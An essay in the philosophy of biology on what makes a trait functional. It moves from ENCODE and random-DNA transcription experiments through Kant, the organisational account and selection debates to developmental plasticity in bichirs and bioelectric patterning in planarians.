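In 2012 ENCODE, a public project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to about 80 per cent of the genome. Two years later Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that only about 8 per cent was under selective constraint, meaning that selection tends to remove changes to it. They compared the human genome with those of other mammals and looked for stretches where insertions and deletions had survived less often than chance would predict.

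ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in at least one kind of biochemical event, such as transcription into RNA or binding by a protein, in at least one type of cell. This standard is weaker than Cummins's, which gives an event a function only if it helps to explain something the cell or body can do. The heart's thumping would count by ENCODE's standard. Rands and colleagues measured something close to selected-effects function. Almost the whole gap between the two figures could therefore come from different meanings of "function", since 80 per cent of the genome may be active while selection preserves the sequence of only 8 per cent.

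Whether introns count as functional depends on the question. Introns are stretches within a gene that the cell transcribes and then cuts out of the RNA. They count if we ask what the cell has to copy to make its proteins, but most of their letters do not if we ask what selection preserves, because most could change without doing any harm. Larry Moran, a biochemist who believes that most of the genome is junk, estimates in Sandwalk's *Pervasive transcription = genes + noise* (2026) that an average protein-coding gene is about 61,760 letters long, mostly because of its introns. The 19,500 such genes total 1.2 billion letters, or 39 per cent of the genome, and other genes bring the share to about 45 per cent. Cells therefore transcribe nearly half the genome in making useful RNA.

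There is still a factual question of whether the unconstrained activity does anything useful. A low rate of constraint does not rule this out, because DNA might be useful in a way that does not depend on its exact sequence. Andrzej Wierzbicki, who studies plants at the University of Michigan, has proposed that cells transcribe their whole genome in order to catch and silence new transposons, which are pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places. He calls the model speculative. Sceptics point out that an onion has about five times as much DNA as a human, and no obvious need for the extra DNA.

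### What cells do with random DNA

If cells transcribe meaningless DNA as often as their own, transcription is no evidence of function. The biologist Sean Eddy proposed testing this in 2013 by putting large amounts of random DNA into cells, and in 2024 two teams published results from roughly this kind of experiment.

Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, reversed a stretch of about 100,000 DNA letters around a human gene. Reversal destroys the gene's instructions but keeps features such as the proportions of the four letters. They put both the original and reversed versions into yeast and into mouse embryonic stem cells. Yeast transcribed both widely, and began transcription at about three times as many places per 100,000 letters as in its own genome. The mouse cells used the forward gene normally but left the reversed version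 silent. Across all repeats of the experiment, they found at most four fragments of RNA from the reversed version, compared with a median of 10 to 30 from geneless stretches of mouse DNA of similar length.

Reversal had also created many extra CG pairs, which attract chemical marks that help keep DNA inactive. The team therefore built a version with no CG pairs, which lost the marks but stayed inactive.

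Luthra, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, also found that yeast cells transcribed nearly all the DNA in them, including more than 99 per cent of the letters in DNA with no evolutionary history in yeast. They reached a different conclusion about human cells, using a computer model that predicted randomised DNA would often show the chemical signs of gene regulation. These signs are not the same as transcription, so both teams could be right.

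The yeast results are more secure than the mouse result, although much of the activity is weak. *Chance promoter activities illuminate the origins of eukaryotic intergenic transcriptions* (2023) reports that between 41 and 63 per cent of random 120-letter sequences can act as promoters (stretches of DNA that start transcription) in yeast, but only about one random promoter in 4,000 is significantly stronger than the typical promoter of a yeast gene. The mouse result comes from one sequence, tested with and without its CG pairs, in one type of cell. Eddy objected that 100,000 letters is too little to establish a baseline, because transcription is patchy on that scale even in normal DNA.

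Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, extended the test to the whole human genome with a deep-learning model that predicts where transcription starts. The model predicted about 2.26 million start sites in the real genome and 523,000 (23 per cent as many) in a reversed one. When the researchers shuffled individual letters across long stretches, it predicted only 101. The baseline therefore depends heavily on which features of real DNA a "random" sequence keeps.

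Adey and colleagues conclude that noise cannot account for most human transcription. They suggest that either selection has favoured the excess transcription or common mutations happen to produce sequences that start transcription. The second explanation would not give the start sites a selected-effects function. Austen Ganley, a member of the team, told Cai (2026), in *“Dark” or “Junk”?*, that it will probably be very hard to tell the two apart for any given transcript. Moran objects that the team ignores introns, and that most of the two million start sites are unlikely to matter in a genome with about 25,000 genes. Counting start sites also does not measure how much DNA the cell transcribes from each one.

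The same laboratory has now tested a human cell line that contains about 35 million letters of DNA from thale cress, a small weed. Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025) quotes a *New Scientist* report that non-coding plant DNA had about 80 per cent as many start sites per thousand letters as non-coding human DNA. Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026), in *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, say that the cells transcribe the plant DNA more sparsely than their own, especially counting only RNA with the tail that cells add to most finished messages. They infer a mixture of noise and function. The 80 per cent figure is much higher than the model's 23 per cent. The two need not match, because plant DNA is not scrambled human DNA, but the experiment is better evidence than the model of what living cells do. It suggests that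 a start site alone is weak evidence of function.

Chance activity can still become useful. Camellato and colleagues took yeast that could not make histidine, an amino acid it needs, and inserted the missing gene beside four of the chance start sites in the reversed DNA. In each case the yeast grew without added histidine. Selection had never favoured those start sites, so before the experiment they had no selected-effects function. On Cummins's account, each start site acquired the function of switching on the gene once it helped to explain how the yeast could grow. If the yeast lived without added histidine for many generations, cells in which the start site broke would die out, and switching on the gene would become the site's selected-effects function too.

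## Purpose as self-maintenance, from Kant to the organisational account

On Cummins's account, an investigator chooses which capacity of a system to explain, and the functions of the parts depend on that choice. But an animal's capacity to stay alive seems to stand out before anyone chooses, because its parts all depend on its staying alive and it stays alive through what they do. Immanuel Kant treated this mutual dependence as the mark of living things in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), and several present-day philosophers have built a theory of function on it.

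### Kant's tree and watch

Kant calls a thing a natural purpose if it is "cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which he thinks produces itself in three ways. It produces other trees of its species. It produces itself as an individual when it grows, by turning the matter it absorbs into wood and leaves. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves, but the leaves also sustain the tree, and repeatedly stripping them off will kill it.

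Kant sets two conditions for a natural purpose. The first is that the parts are possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, since nobody can explain the shape of its wheels without mentioning the watch. The second is that the parts produce one another, so that each exists by means of the others as well as for their sake. A watch fails this condition because one wheel moves another but does not make it, and the watch cannot replace a lost wheel or repair itself. Even Paley's imaginary watch, which produced other watches, would meet the second condition only if its own wheels produced and maintained one another.

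According to Kant, we normally explain a whole by its parts and the forces between them. We understand only one case in which the whole comes first, where a maker thinks of it in advance and shapes the parts to suit. An organism looks like a whole of that sort, but we observe no maker, and an outside maker is a poor model for something that makes itself. Kant did not claim to know that organisms really have purposes, but he concluded that we have to judge them as if they were purposes, because otherwise we would not know what to look for. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar gland, for example, usually learns something by asking what it is for. Kant called the principle behind such questions regulative, meaning that it guides inquiry but does not describe what organisms are in themselves. He allowed that a mind unlike ours might not need it, but thought no human Newton would ever explain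 a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone.

In *Biological Organization*, Bich describes two ways of following Kant today. Some philosophers keep purpose as a tool for finding explanations. Others look for a physical process that fits Kant's description, so that purpose can become an ordinary scientific concept. The organisational account takes the second approach. Its answer to Kant's puzzle is that a whole can help produce its own parts without any mind, if the whole at one time helps produce the parts it has later.

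### Constraints that maintain one another

An organism's materials are always breaking down. Many proteins last only hours or days, and a cell has to keep replacing them. The organisational account describes this turnover in terms of constraints, which are things that shape a process but stay unchanged while it runs. An artery channels blood, and its wall is much the same after a heartbeat as before. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and is intact afterwards. Over longer periods both wear out, and other processes have to rebuild them.

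One constraint depends on another if the second shapes a process that builds or maintains the first. A set of constraints has closure if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. The heart and lungs belong to such a set. The heart pumps the blood that lung tissue needs to renew itself, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps heart muscle alive. A system with closure is still open to its surroundings, since food and oxygen must come in and heat and waste must go out.

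In 2017 Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued that closure gives an organism a goal. An organism's activity helps bring about the conditions its own existence depends on, and they identify its goal with maintaining those conditions. A marble released in a bowl also regularly ends up at the bottom, but its existence does not depend on getting there.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, had already derived functions from this kind of organisation. On their definition, a trait has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

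1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart contributes by pumping blood, which carries nutrients and waste and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body in turn builds the heart and keeps it alive, and also makes lungs, kidneys and other organs that contribute differently. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart. Oxygen in the air fails the second condition because the animal does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional. The standard a heart has to meet is a case of Aristotle's hypothetical necessity, because the heart must pump if the animal is to stay alive.

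On this account, effects that most theories exclude can also be functions. The heart's thumping helps doctors to diagnose disease, which can keep the patient, and therefore the heart, alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that thumping might therefore be a "secondary" function of the heart, and supporting glasses a secondary function of the nose. Pumping is the heart's primary function because even the most basic organisation that can maintain a human heart requires it. They can therefore still distinguish pumping from thumping, but they give up the usual view that thumping is a mere by-product.

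Malfunction is harder to explain. A heart that has stopped contributing to the body fails the first condition of the definition, so it seems to have no function and therefore cannot malfunction. Mossio and colleagues answer by applying the definition to types of trait in classes of system. On this view, the heart malfunctions because human beings belong to a class whose members need hearts that pump. The answer works only if we can say what puts a patient in that class. Present organisation is an awkward basis, because the patient's organisation is what has gone wrong. Millikan could appeal to descent, but an account based on what the organism is doing now cannot do so without becoming a different kind of account.

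Bich thinks closure alone gives too thin an account of purpose, since it covers only how the system lasts as a result of what its parts do. Organisms also adjust what their parts do. When blood sugar rises after a meal, cells in the pancreas release insulin, which makes other tissues take up glucose. When blood sugar falls, other pancreatic cells release glucagon, and the liver puts glucose back into the blood. The gut and nervous system even trigger some insulin release before sugar from a meal reaches the blood. For Bich, this regulation allows an organism to select among possible activities according to its needs.

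### Why a candle flame is supposed to fall short

A candle flame maintains itself too. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases. If it stopped doing these things, it would go out. Yet few people would say that any part of a flame has a function.

Mossio and colleagues exclude the flame by their third condition. Many chemicals take part in the burning, but they all feed into one pattern, the flame itself, and no distinct part makes its own contribution. A living cell, by contrast, makes a membrane that keeps its chemicals concentrated and DNA that serves as a template for its proteins. Later versions of the theory instead hold that closure itself requires several parts that depend on one another, so a flame does not have closure (Holt 2020, *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*).

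This is reasonable for flames, but hurricanes are less clear. Mossio and colleagues class them with flames as systems whose components have no functions. But a mature hurricane has a ring of rising air around its eye and a flow of warm, moist air near the sea surface. The inflow supplies the ring with heat and moisture, and the rising air helps keep the pressure low, which draws in more air. If these count as distinct structures, the hurricane has a little of the organisation that is supposed to be special to life. Organisational theorists could accept that differentiation comes in degrees, but they would then have to accept that functions do too.

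### Closure and form

Closure explains some of what Aristotle used form to explain. In both cases, an explanation of the parts has to mention the whole, and the whole is more than a heap. Like the form of Aristotle's syllable, closure is not one more ingredient. It also explains why a fox that has just died is so unlike a live one. Nearly all its parts are still there, but they have stopped maintaining one another.

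Closure is a relation among parts that already exist, whereas Aquinas's substantial form is supposed to make each part exist as the thing it is. An organisational theorist can therefore say that an oxygen atom stays the same when it enters an animal's body and that only its relations change. An animal can still differ deeply from a watch, because only the animal has closure.

Transplants are also easier to describe. A pig kidney that cleans a patient's blood and lives on the patient's oxygen contributes to the body that maintains it, whatever DNA its cells carry. The 2009 definition creates a small difficulty, because the patient's body did not produce the kidney. The version that Moreno and Mossio published in 2015, which Holt quotes, requires only that the organisation maintain the part, so it includes the kidney.

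Aristotle's form accounts for an organism's development towards maturity, which closure does not obviously do. An acorn's growth has the mature oak as its end, although the acorn does not yet have leaves or a trunk to maintain. Closure describes how an organism keeps itself going at each stage, but a seedling that never matured might still maintain itself.

### Traits that serve the next generation

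Sperm do nothing to keep a male animal alive, so they seem to fail the first condition, and the account seems to imply that they have no function. The same is true of behaviour that helps only the young.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply that the relevant system can be larger than one animal. A parent and its offspring have the same kind of organisation, and the parent's gives rise to the offspring's, so the two can count as stages of a single system that outlasts each of them. Sperm help to maintain that system, which in turn produces more sperm.

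The philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that this turns the organisational account into an account by causal history. The sperm of a donkey alive today exist because earlier sperm helped its ancestors to reproduce, which is the sort of fact Millikan appeals to. Those sperm did not help to produce the donkey itself. The argument also applies to other organs. Hearts have helped to keep the line of donkeys going too, so if the longer system fixes the function of sperm, it is hard to see why it should not also fix the function of hearts.

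In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) answer that closure is a pattern of mutual dependence, described without reference to time. Ascribing a function to a trait means locating it in that pattern, and the relevant system is not the line of ancestors. Bich reports that they agree their account resembles historical ones in explaining why a trait is present, but deny that it relies on natural selection.

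The reply succeeds in showing that the organisational account does not depend on selection. If a line of organisms reproduced without any variation, selection could not act on them, but their reproductive organs would still have functions on the organisational account, though not on Neander's. The reply is less successful in showing that the account does not depend on history. A timeless pattern can show where sperm fit in the life of donkeys, but a series of earlier events caused this donkey's sperm to exist. Holt notes that the dependencies form a circle only in abstraction, and that over time they form a chain. Even a heart exists this afternoon partly because it pumped this morning. To explain why parts are there, as its defenders want, the account has to refer to the past, though for a heart the relevant past may be very short.

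### Cells that kill themselves

Holt presents a harder case, in which a part destroys the system that contains it. Animal cells can die by an orderly process called apoptosis, which kills about ten billion cells a day in an adult human. The enzyme caspase-3 cuts a protein that had inhibited a DNA-destroying enzyme, and the cell shrinks and breaks into fragments that other cells consume. Apoptosis removes the tissue between a developing embryo's fingers and eliminates cells with damaged DNA. Biologists readily say that caspase-3 has a function.

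Holt raises three objections to the natural reply that caspase-3, which plainly does not maintain the cell, maintains the animal instead. First, organisational theorists themselves hold that single cells are too small to act as constraints on a whole animal, and that only large groups of cells do so. Second, the enzyme is destroyed along with the cell, so its activity does not help to maintain the enzyme itself. Third, if the parts of a cell can work for the animal, a theorist needs some reason to say that the cell's membrane works for the cell.

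A defender of the organisational account could consider caspase-3 in general instead of one batch. By removing a cell that would have become a tumour, the enzyme helps the animal to survive and make more caspase-3. Holt favours a proposal of this kind by Craig Delancey, who distinguishes the functions of parts that sustain themselves from those of parts that help to produce more of the same type. The drawback is that the second sort involves no causal loop, because the effects of one part lead to another part and never back to the first. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno rejected the division partly because they wanted a single theory, but Holt thinks that biology does not support one.

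Delancey's division seems not to go far enough for some single-celled algae. They too undergo apoptosis, and Holt describes research in which a dying cell helped neighbours of its own strain and harmed neighbours of another. The cell is not part of a larger body that its death could maintain. Biologists explain the death by its benefit to relatives that carry the same genes, which is an explanation by natural selection.

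### The parts of a panic disorder

Self-killing cells suggest that the organisational account recognises too few functions, but Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that it also recognises too many. He criticises theories on which a part can gain a function by helping to maintain a system and thereby itself. Boorse's leaking hose had already shown that persisting because of its effects is not enough to give something a function. Organisational theorists respond by adding the condition of differentiation, and Garson offers panic disorder as a case that meets this condition but has no functions.

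Someone feels light-headed in a yoga class, mistakes it for a heart attack, and panics. Afterwards she watches her body more closely, notices more odd sensations, and misreads those too. She also avoids yoga, so she never learns that the posture was harmless. Vigilance, false belief and avoidance each help cause further attacks, and the attacks strengthen all three. The parts contribute in different ways to maintaining the cycle, yet clinicians describe panic disorder as a dysfunction and do not say that vigilance is there to produce attacks.

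One reply is to count only contributions to the whole organism's survival as functions. Garson objects that this abandons the account's generality, since its defenders also apply it to ecosystems. He also considers the reply that parts of a virus or a tumour have functions although they harm the patient, so perhaps the parts of a panic disorder do too. Garson agrees about tumours, but says that their cells compete and evolve new defences against treatment, whereas panic disorder merely perpetuates itself.

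That answer will persuade only people who already think that functions come from selection. The appeal to clinicians is not decisive either. They call panic disorder a dysfunction of the patient, but they would say the same of a tumour, and Garson is willing to attribute functions to a tumour's parts. A more promising defence would be to require that a system physically build its parts. A panic disorder adjusts a brain that the rest of the body builds and feeds, much as a flame uses a wick it did not make. But Mossio and colleagues state the second condition in terms of producing and maintaining a trait "under some constraints", and the cycle of panic does seem to produce and maintain the patient's vigilance. The definition as it stands therefore includes the example, and a stricter one would have to specify which kinds of building count.

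### Goals that come from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock reject the assumption that an organism's goals must come from within it. They think something pursues a goal when a larger field surrounds and guides it. A bacterium swimming towards food moves through a chemical gradient, with higher concentrations nearer the food. If a current knocks the bacterium off course, the gradient will still guide it back, and it will also guide bacteria that start elsewhere. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship works similarly. The field need only be outside the thing it guides, so chemical gradients within an embryo can direct the embryo's cells.

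This explains something that closure leaves out. A bacterium needs food to maintain itself, but that need does not determine which direction the food is in, whereas the gradient guides the bacterium towards it. The theory also covers torpedoes, which pursue targets but do not maintain themselves. However, a gradient guides only things equipped to respond to it. A dead bacterium drifts in the same field, and a chemical that attracts one species may repel another. Miguel García-Valdecasas criticised the field theory in 2025. He and Deacon had earlier argued that function lies in the work an organism does to hold off decay. On that view, a field can steer a bacterium towards food but is not what makes reaching the food good for it.

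The two accounts differ over what counts as a mistake. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the gut bacterium *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. The field guides the bacterium as reliably as a gradient of sugar would, and the bacterium returns to its course just as persistently. If guidance by a field is enough for having a goal, the bacterium has succeeded when it arrives. The organisational account lets us call this a mistake, because swimming up a gradient helps to maintain the bacterium only when there is something at the end that it can use.

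## Whether natural selection and form explain the same thing

An embryo builds organs that it does not yet have, and closure does not obviously explain this. Aristotle explained it by form. A follower of Darwin will say instead that animals have eyes because eyes helped their ancestors to survive. These answers may not be rivals, because "Why do animals have eyes?" can mean either why a population is full of animals with eyes or why this embryo is growing them.

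### Sober's classroom

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober argues that natural selection explains only the makeup of populations. He imagines a classroom where every child reads at third-grade level because the school admitted only children who passed a reading test at that level. The test explains why the room is full of children who read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, can do so. To explain that, we would have to look at Sam's lessons and home life.

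On this view, selection explains why long-necked giraffes make up the population by explaining which giraffes survived and bred. But an individual giraffe has a long neck because of the genes it inherited and how it developed.

Neander replied in 1988 that the comparison leaves out the cumulative effect of selection. The school's test does not affect how later children learn to read, whereas each round of selection changes the population in which the next mutations occur. Suppose an improved eye needs two mutations, A and B, in a population of 100,000 animals where each offspring copies a single parent. B occurs in one birth in a million. While only 1,000 animals carry A, B will turn up among their offspring about once in a thousand generations. After selection has spread A to the whole population, this will happen about once in ten generations.

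Neander is right that selection therefore helps to explain how complex eyes arose, not just why they became common. But Sober can accept this, because he was asking whether selection explains why a particular animal has a trait rather than lacking it. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, notes that another philosopher of biology, Denis Walsh, accused Neander in 1998 of misrepresenting the debate by putting the origin of traits at its centre.

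### Whether the same animal could have lacked the trait

Sober's argument depends on what would have happened if selection had acted differently. Suppose one animal has sharp teeth and another has blunt teeth. Selection favours sharp teeth, so the sharp-toothed animal survives and has a sharp-toothed offspring, while the other dies without any. If selection had favoured blunt teeth, the blunt-toothed animal would have had a blunt-toothed one instead. Selection therefore explains why a sharp-toothed offspring exists and a blunt-toothed one does not. But the two offspring would have been different individuals, so selection does not explain why the actual one has sharp teeth instead of blunt ones.

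Mohan Matthen complicated the case in 1999 by considering animals with two parents. If selection had gone differently, a female might have mated with a different male. Matthen asked what justifies Sober's assumption that her offspring would then have been a different individual. Sober seems to need the principle that nobody could have had different parents, which the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. Many philosophers saw this as a weakness in Sober's position, since the principle does not come from biology.

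Helgeson answers that Sober's opponents also need a principle of identity, to explain why the blunt-toothed animal in the alternative history would be the same individual as the sharp-toothed one in ours. We usually settle such questions by continuity. If you had trained harder, you might have finished a race, and the person who finished would be you because the two histories share your life up to the day the training changed. Continuity can't settle the question when the histories separate before the animal is conceived, as they must if selection among its ancestors is to make the difference.

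Some cases do not have this problem. Cheng argues in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* (2025) that symbiosis, gene transfer between organisms, and selection among genes all provide counterexamples to Sober's general claim. For instance, a bacterium can pick up an antibiotic-resistance gene from a neighbour. If selection had not made the gene common, the same bacterium might never have met it. Here continuity settles that it is the same individual, and selection helps explain why that individual is resistant. But animals do not get their eyes this way, so Sober's claim may still hold for them.

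If Sober is right, selection leaves the question about the embryo entirely to inheritance and development, where a defender of Aristotle would look for form. If Neander is right, selection is part of the history behind this embryo's eye, but we still have to explain how its cells become a lens and a retina, each in the right place. The embryo would develop the same way if selection stopped today. Either view therefore leaves something that form could explain, but genes, proteins and cells could explain it too, and the dispute gives no reason to prefer form.

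Sober's argument does not refute the selected-effects theory either. Selection can explain why an animal with a heart exists here instead of a different animal without one. That animal's heart therefore exists partly because earlier hearts pumped, as Millikan's definition requires.

### Species without fixed natures

Form can explain an embryo's growth only if living things have forms of the right sort, and many biologists think that evolution rules this out. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr contrasted typological thinking, which treats individual animals as imperfect copies of a fixed type, with population thinking, which treats the varied individuals as real and the average as an abstraction. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1965 that the search for essential traits had held back classification for two thousand years. Species change gradually, so a species need not have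 any trait that all its members share and nothing else has.

This may be historically unfair. *Essentialism and natural kinds*, by John Wilkins, denies that naturalists before Darwin ever classified species by essences in this way. But the objection to forms does not depend on who believed in them.

Sober gave a stronger version of it in 1980. He attributed to Aristotle a "natural state model", on which each kind of thing has a state that it reaches unless something interferes. Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian statistician, reasoned this way when he treated the varied chest sizes of Scottish soldiers as failed attempts to produce one average man. Sober replied that modern genetics has no place for a natural state, because the same genes produce different results in different environments and genetics gives no basis for calling one result natural. Red-eared slider turtle eggs,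 for example, hatch as males at 26 °C and as females at 31 °C, so it makes no sense to ask which sex an egg would become if temperature did not interfere.

Talpsepp points out in *Evolutionary Theory, Anti-Essentialist Consensus and the Roles of Different Notions of Essence* that most of these arguments against essence apply only to an inner nature that all members of a kind share. Some philosophers instead define a species by its relations, so an animal is a tiger because of its place in a line of descent. This definition fits evolution well but does not help Aristotle, because belonging to a line of descent does not make an embryo grow.

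Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, argues that a species has an essence that is at least partly internal, and mostly genetic, because something inside the animals must explain general truths about them. For example, Indian rhinos have one horn and African rhinos have two, and shared ancestry alone does not produce a horn. He is right that the cause must be inside the rhino. But the genes behind the horn could vary between rhinos, and other species could share many of them, so the cause of a typical trait need not be what makes an animal a rhino.

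### Natures as capacities to develop

In 2006 Walsh proposed that an organism's inner nature is instead its capacity to develop into a working member of its kind, adjusting its parts to one another and to its surroundings as it grows. The turtles don't count against this view, because a turtle egg's capacity to develop includes responding to temperature.

Walsh also argued that evolution depends on such capacities. A mutation that lengthened a leg bone would be useless if the muscles, nerves and blood vessels did not grow to match. They usually do, without needing mutations of their own. In 1942 the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat, born without working forelegs, that learned to hop on its hind legs. After it died, he found that its hind leg bones, pelvis and muscles had developed unusual shapes that suited hopping. If organisms could not adjust to change like this, there would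 be far fewer useful mutations for selection to spread.

Walsh's natures therefore cover the growth towards maturity that closure left out. Such a nature is a capacity to adjust rather than a fixed plan, and it may differ slightly between any two goats. Walsh can accept that variation more easily than Aristotle could, but it is then less clear that all goats share one nature.

Austin, in *Aristotelian Essentialism*, grants that the objections refute the traditional theory and tries to build a better one from dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain trigger, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. One disposition can link a range of triggers to a range of results, so it can produce varied bodies. Austin finds such dispositions in developmental modules, networks of genes that regulate one another and together control the growth of a particular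 structure.

An experiment on fruit flies illustrates how such a module works. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel switched on a gene called *eyeless* in parts of the larvae where it is normally inactive. The adult flies had extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The mouse version of the gene also produced extra eyes in the flies, and these were the many-faceted eyes of a fly. The gene triggers the eye's development, but the fly's own cells contain most of what is needed to build it.

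This supports Austin's claim that stable capacities underlie the variety of living bodies. It also shows that the capacities do not correspond to species, since flies and mice share much of the machinery that starts eye development. Austin accepts that his essences sort organisms by how they develop and were never meant for classification. A greater difficulty is that an animal has many modules, whereas Aquinas held that it has a single form that makes it one thing. *Typology and natural kinds in evo devo*, by Ingo Brigandt, argues instead that modules can be natural kinds although they vary and change over time, so biologists can use them in explanations without supposing that they are essences.

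David Oderberg defends the older view in *Real Essentialism* (2007). He is a Thomist and holds that each organism has one substantial form, which no list of genes or dispositions can replace. The kinds that forms determine need not match the species that biologists recognise. Thomists traditionally define a human being as a rational animal, so a rational animal from another planet would share our nature but none of our ancestors. When the boundary between two kinds is unclear, Oderberg blames the limits of our knowledge, not vagueness in the kinds themselves.

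Oderberg's view is consistent with evolution. Matter can lose one form and take on another, and a new kind could begin in that way. But if forms have sharp boundaries, some parents must have had offspring with a different form from theirs, although they resembled each other as closely as parents and offspring usually do. Aristotle's best reason for identifying a living thing's nature with its form was that human beings come from human beings. Oderberg has to allow exceptions to this, and biologists could not tell where they occurred.

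### Are these Aristotle's forms?

In *Modern Biological Neo-Teleologism vs. Aristotle's Genuine Telos*, Koutroufinis (2016) argues that modern theories of purpose have kept only half of Aristotle's idea. In the *Physics*, an end is both the final state of a process and something worth reaching. Modern theorists usually explain only how matter arrives at a final state, but they still use words like "aim" and "goal". Koutroufinis's example is a missile that corrects its course by radar until it hits a ship, a result that matters to the people who fire it but not to the missile.

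This criticism applies to Austin, who counts a system as directed towards an end if it keeps producing that end when disturbed, as the missile does. Walsh has a better answer, because the adjustments he describes keep the organism alive, and a missile does nothing to keep itself in existence. But then the difference between a goat and a missile comes from self-maintenance, which the organisational account can explain without mentioning form.

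Koutroufinis also says that Aristotle would never have believed that blind processes could produce even a cell. On Meyer's reading, the elements might be enough, and form explains why the result is so reliable. Walsh's capacities come close to form in that sense, but they are much weaker than form in Aquinas's sense, because nothing in Walsh's theory requires an animal's form to make its flesh and bone what they are. Oderberg's forms do make flesh and bone what they are, but they add little that a biologist could use to explain how an animal grows.

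### Fish that grew up on land

The Senegal bichir, *Polypterus senegalus*, is an African fish that has lungs as well as gills and can drag itself over land with its front fins. In 2014, Emily Standen, Trina Du and Hans Larsson used it to test how much a change of surroundings can alter a growing body. They raised young bichirs for eight months in tanks with a few millimetres of water and a mist to keep their skin moist, and raised a control group in ordinary aquariums. Then they filmed fish from both groups walking.

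The fish from the damp tanks walked better. They planted their fins closer to the middle of the body, held their heads higher and slipped less. The bones that support the front fins had also grown into different shapes, which seemed to give the fins more room to move. The researchers noted that fossils show similar changes in the shoulder bones of fish related to the first four-legged animals.

Later studies found that the effects go beyond bone. Kimura, Nakamuta and Nikaido (2023), in *Plastic loss of motile cilia in the gills of Polypterus*, reported that fish that grew up on land lost the tiny moving hairs on their gills, which may help to drive water over the gills or clear away particles. *Walking elicits muscle functional changes in the pectoral fin of Polypterus senegalus* (2025) reports that long periods on land also cause a shift from muscle fibres that use oxygen to fibres that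 can work without it, but nobody knows exactly what drives this change.

A defender of form can point out that bones, muscles and behaviour changed together to suit the new conditions, within one lifetime and without new mutations. The fish's ancestors need not have had fin bones of quite this shape, so selection did not favour the shape itself. This looks like an example of Walsh's capacity, with the fish as a whole adjusting its parts to a way of life.

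A mechanist can explain much of this part by part. Bone grows thicker where it carries a load, and muscle changes with use, because their cells respond to mechanical stress. Lutek, Foster and Standen (2022), in *Behaviour and muscle activity across the aquatic–terrestrial transition in Polypterus senegalus*, lowered the water level in steps while recording the fish's movements and muscle activity. Such measurements could show which stresses matter. As for the gills, Kimura and colleagues found that the hairs also disappeared in fish kept in water high in carbon dioxide. So at least one of the changes does not require life on land, and a simple chemical signal may be enough to produce it.

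Selection may also explain why bichirs can adjust in this way, since a fish that lives in shallow, swampy water may sometimes have to leave it. If so, the new bone shapes have what Millikan calls a derived function, as the cuttlefish's new pattern does. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it did not show that the changes are heritable, because the researchers did not breed from the fish. It does show that genes and ancestry alone do not determine the shape of a bichir's fin bones, which everyone in this debate can accept.

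### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Which part grows at which end seems to depend partly on electricity. Every living cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by moving charged atoms, or ions, in and out. Channels called gap junctions let ions pass between neighbouring cells, so the voltages form a pattern across the body.

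Fallon Durant, Michael Levin and their colleagues disturbed this pattern in 2017. They cut middle pieces from planarians (*Dugesia japonica*), kept them for three days in a solution of octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and then moved them to plain water. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others became normal-looking worms. But when the researchers cut up these worms weeks later, in plain water, about a quarter of the new middle pieces grew two heads. The worms had kept an altered voltage pattern that had no visible effect until the next injury.

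Planarian worms that grow two heads after treatment with octanol go on producing two-headed worms. Néstor Oviedo and colleagues found this in an earlier experiment, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) reports that it continues long after the drug has left the worms' tissues. Octanol does not change the DNA sequence, so worms with the same genes can reliably regrow different bodies.

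*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) describes a related experiment on another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which has a pointed head. The same sort of treatment made some worms grow rounder heads like those of other species, although their genes were normal. Over the following weeks, the heads gradually returned to the usual shape for *G. dorotocephala*.

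Some biologists describe such results in language close to Aristotle's. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) treats voltage patterns as stored "setpoints" for the anatomy the cells will build, much as a thermostat stores a temperature. *Bioelectric networks* (2023) cites work in which a brief electrical signal caused tissue to form a whole eye, although the signal contained no instructions for the lens or the retina. A defender of form can say that the end is in place before growth begins, concerns the whole organ or body, and is not in the genes.

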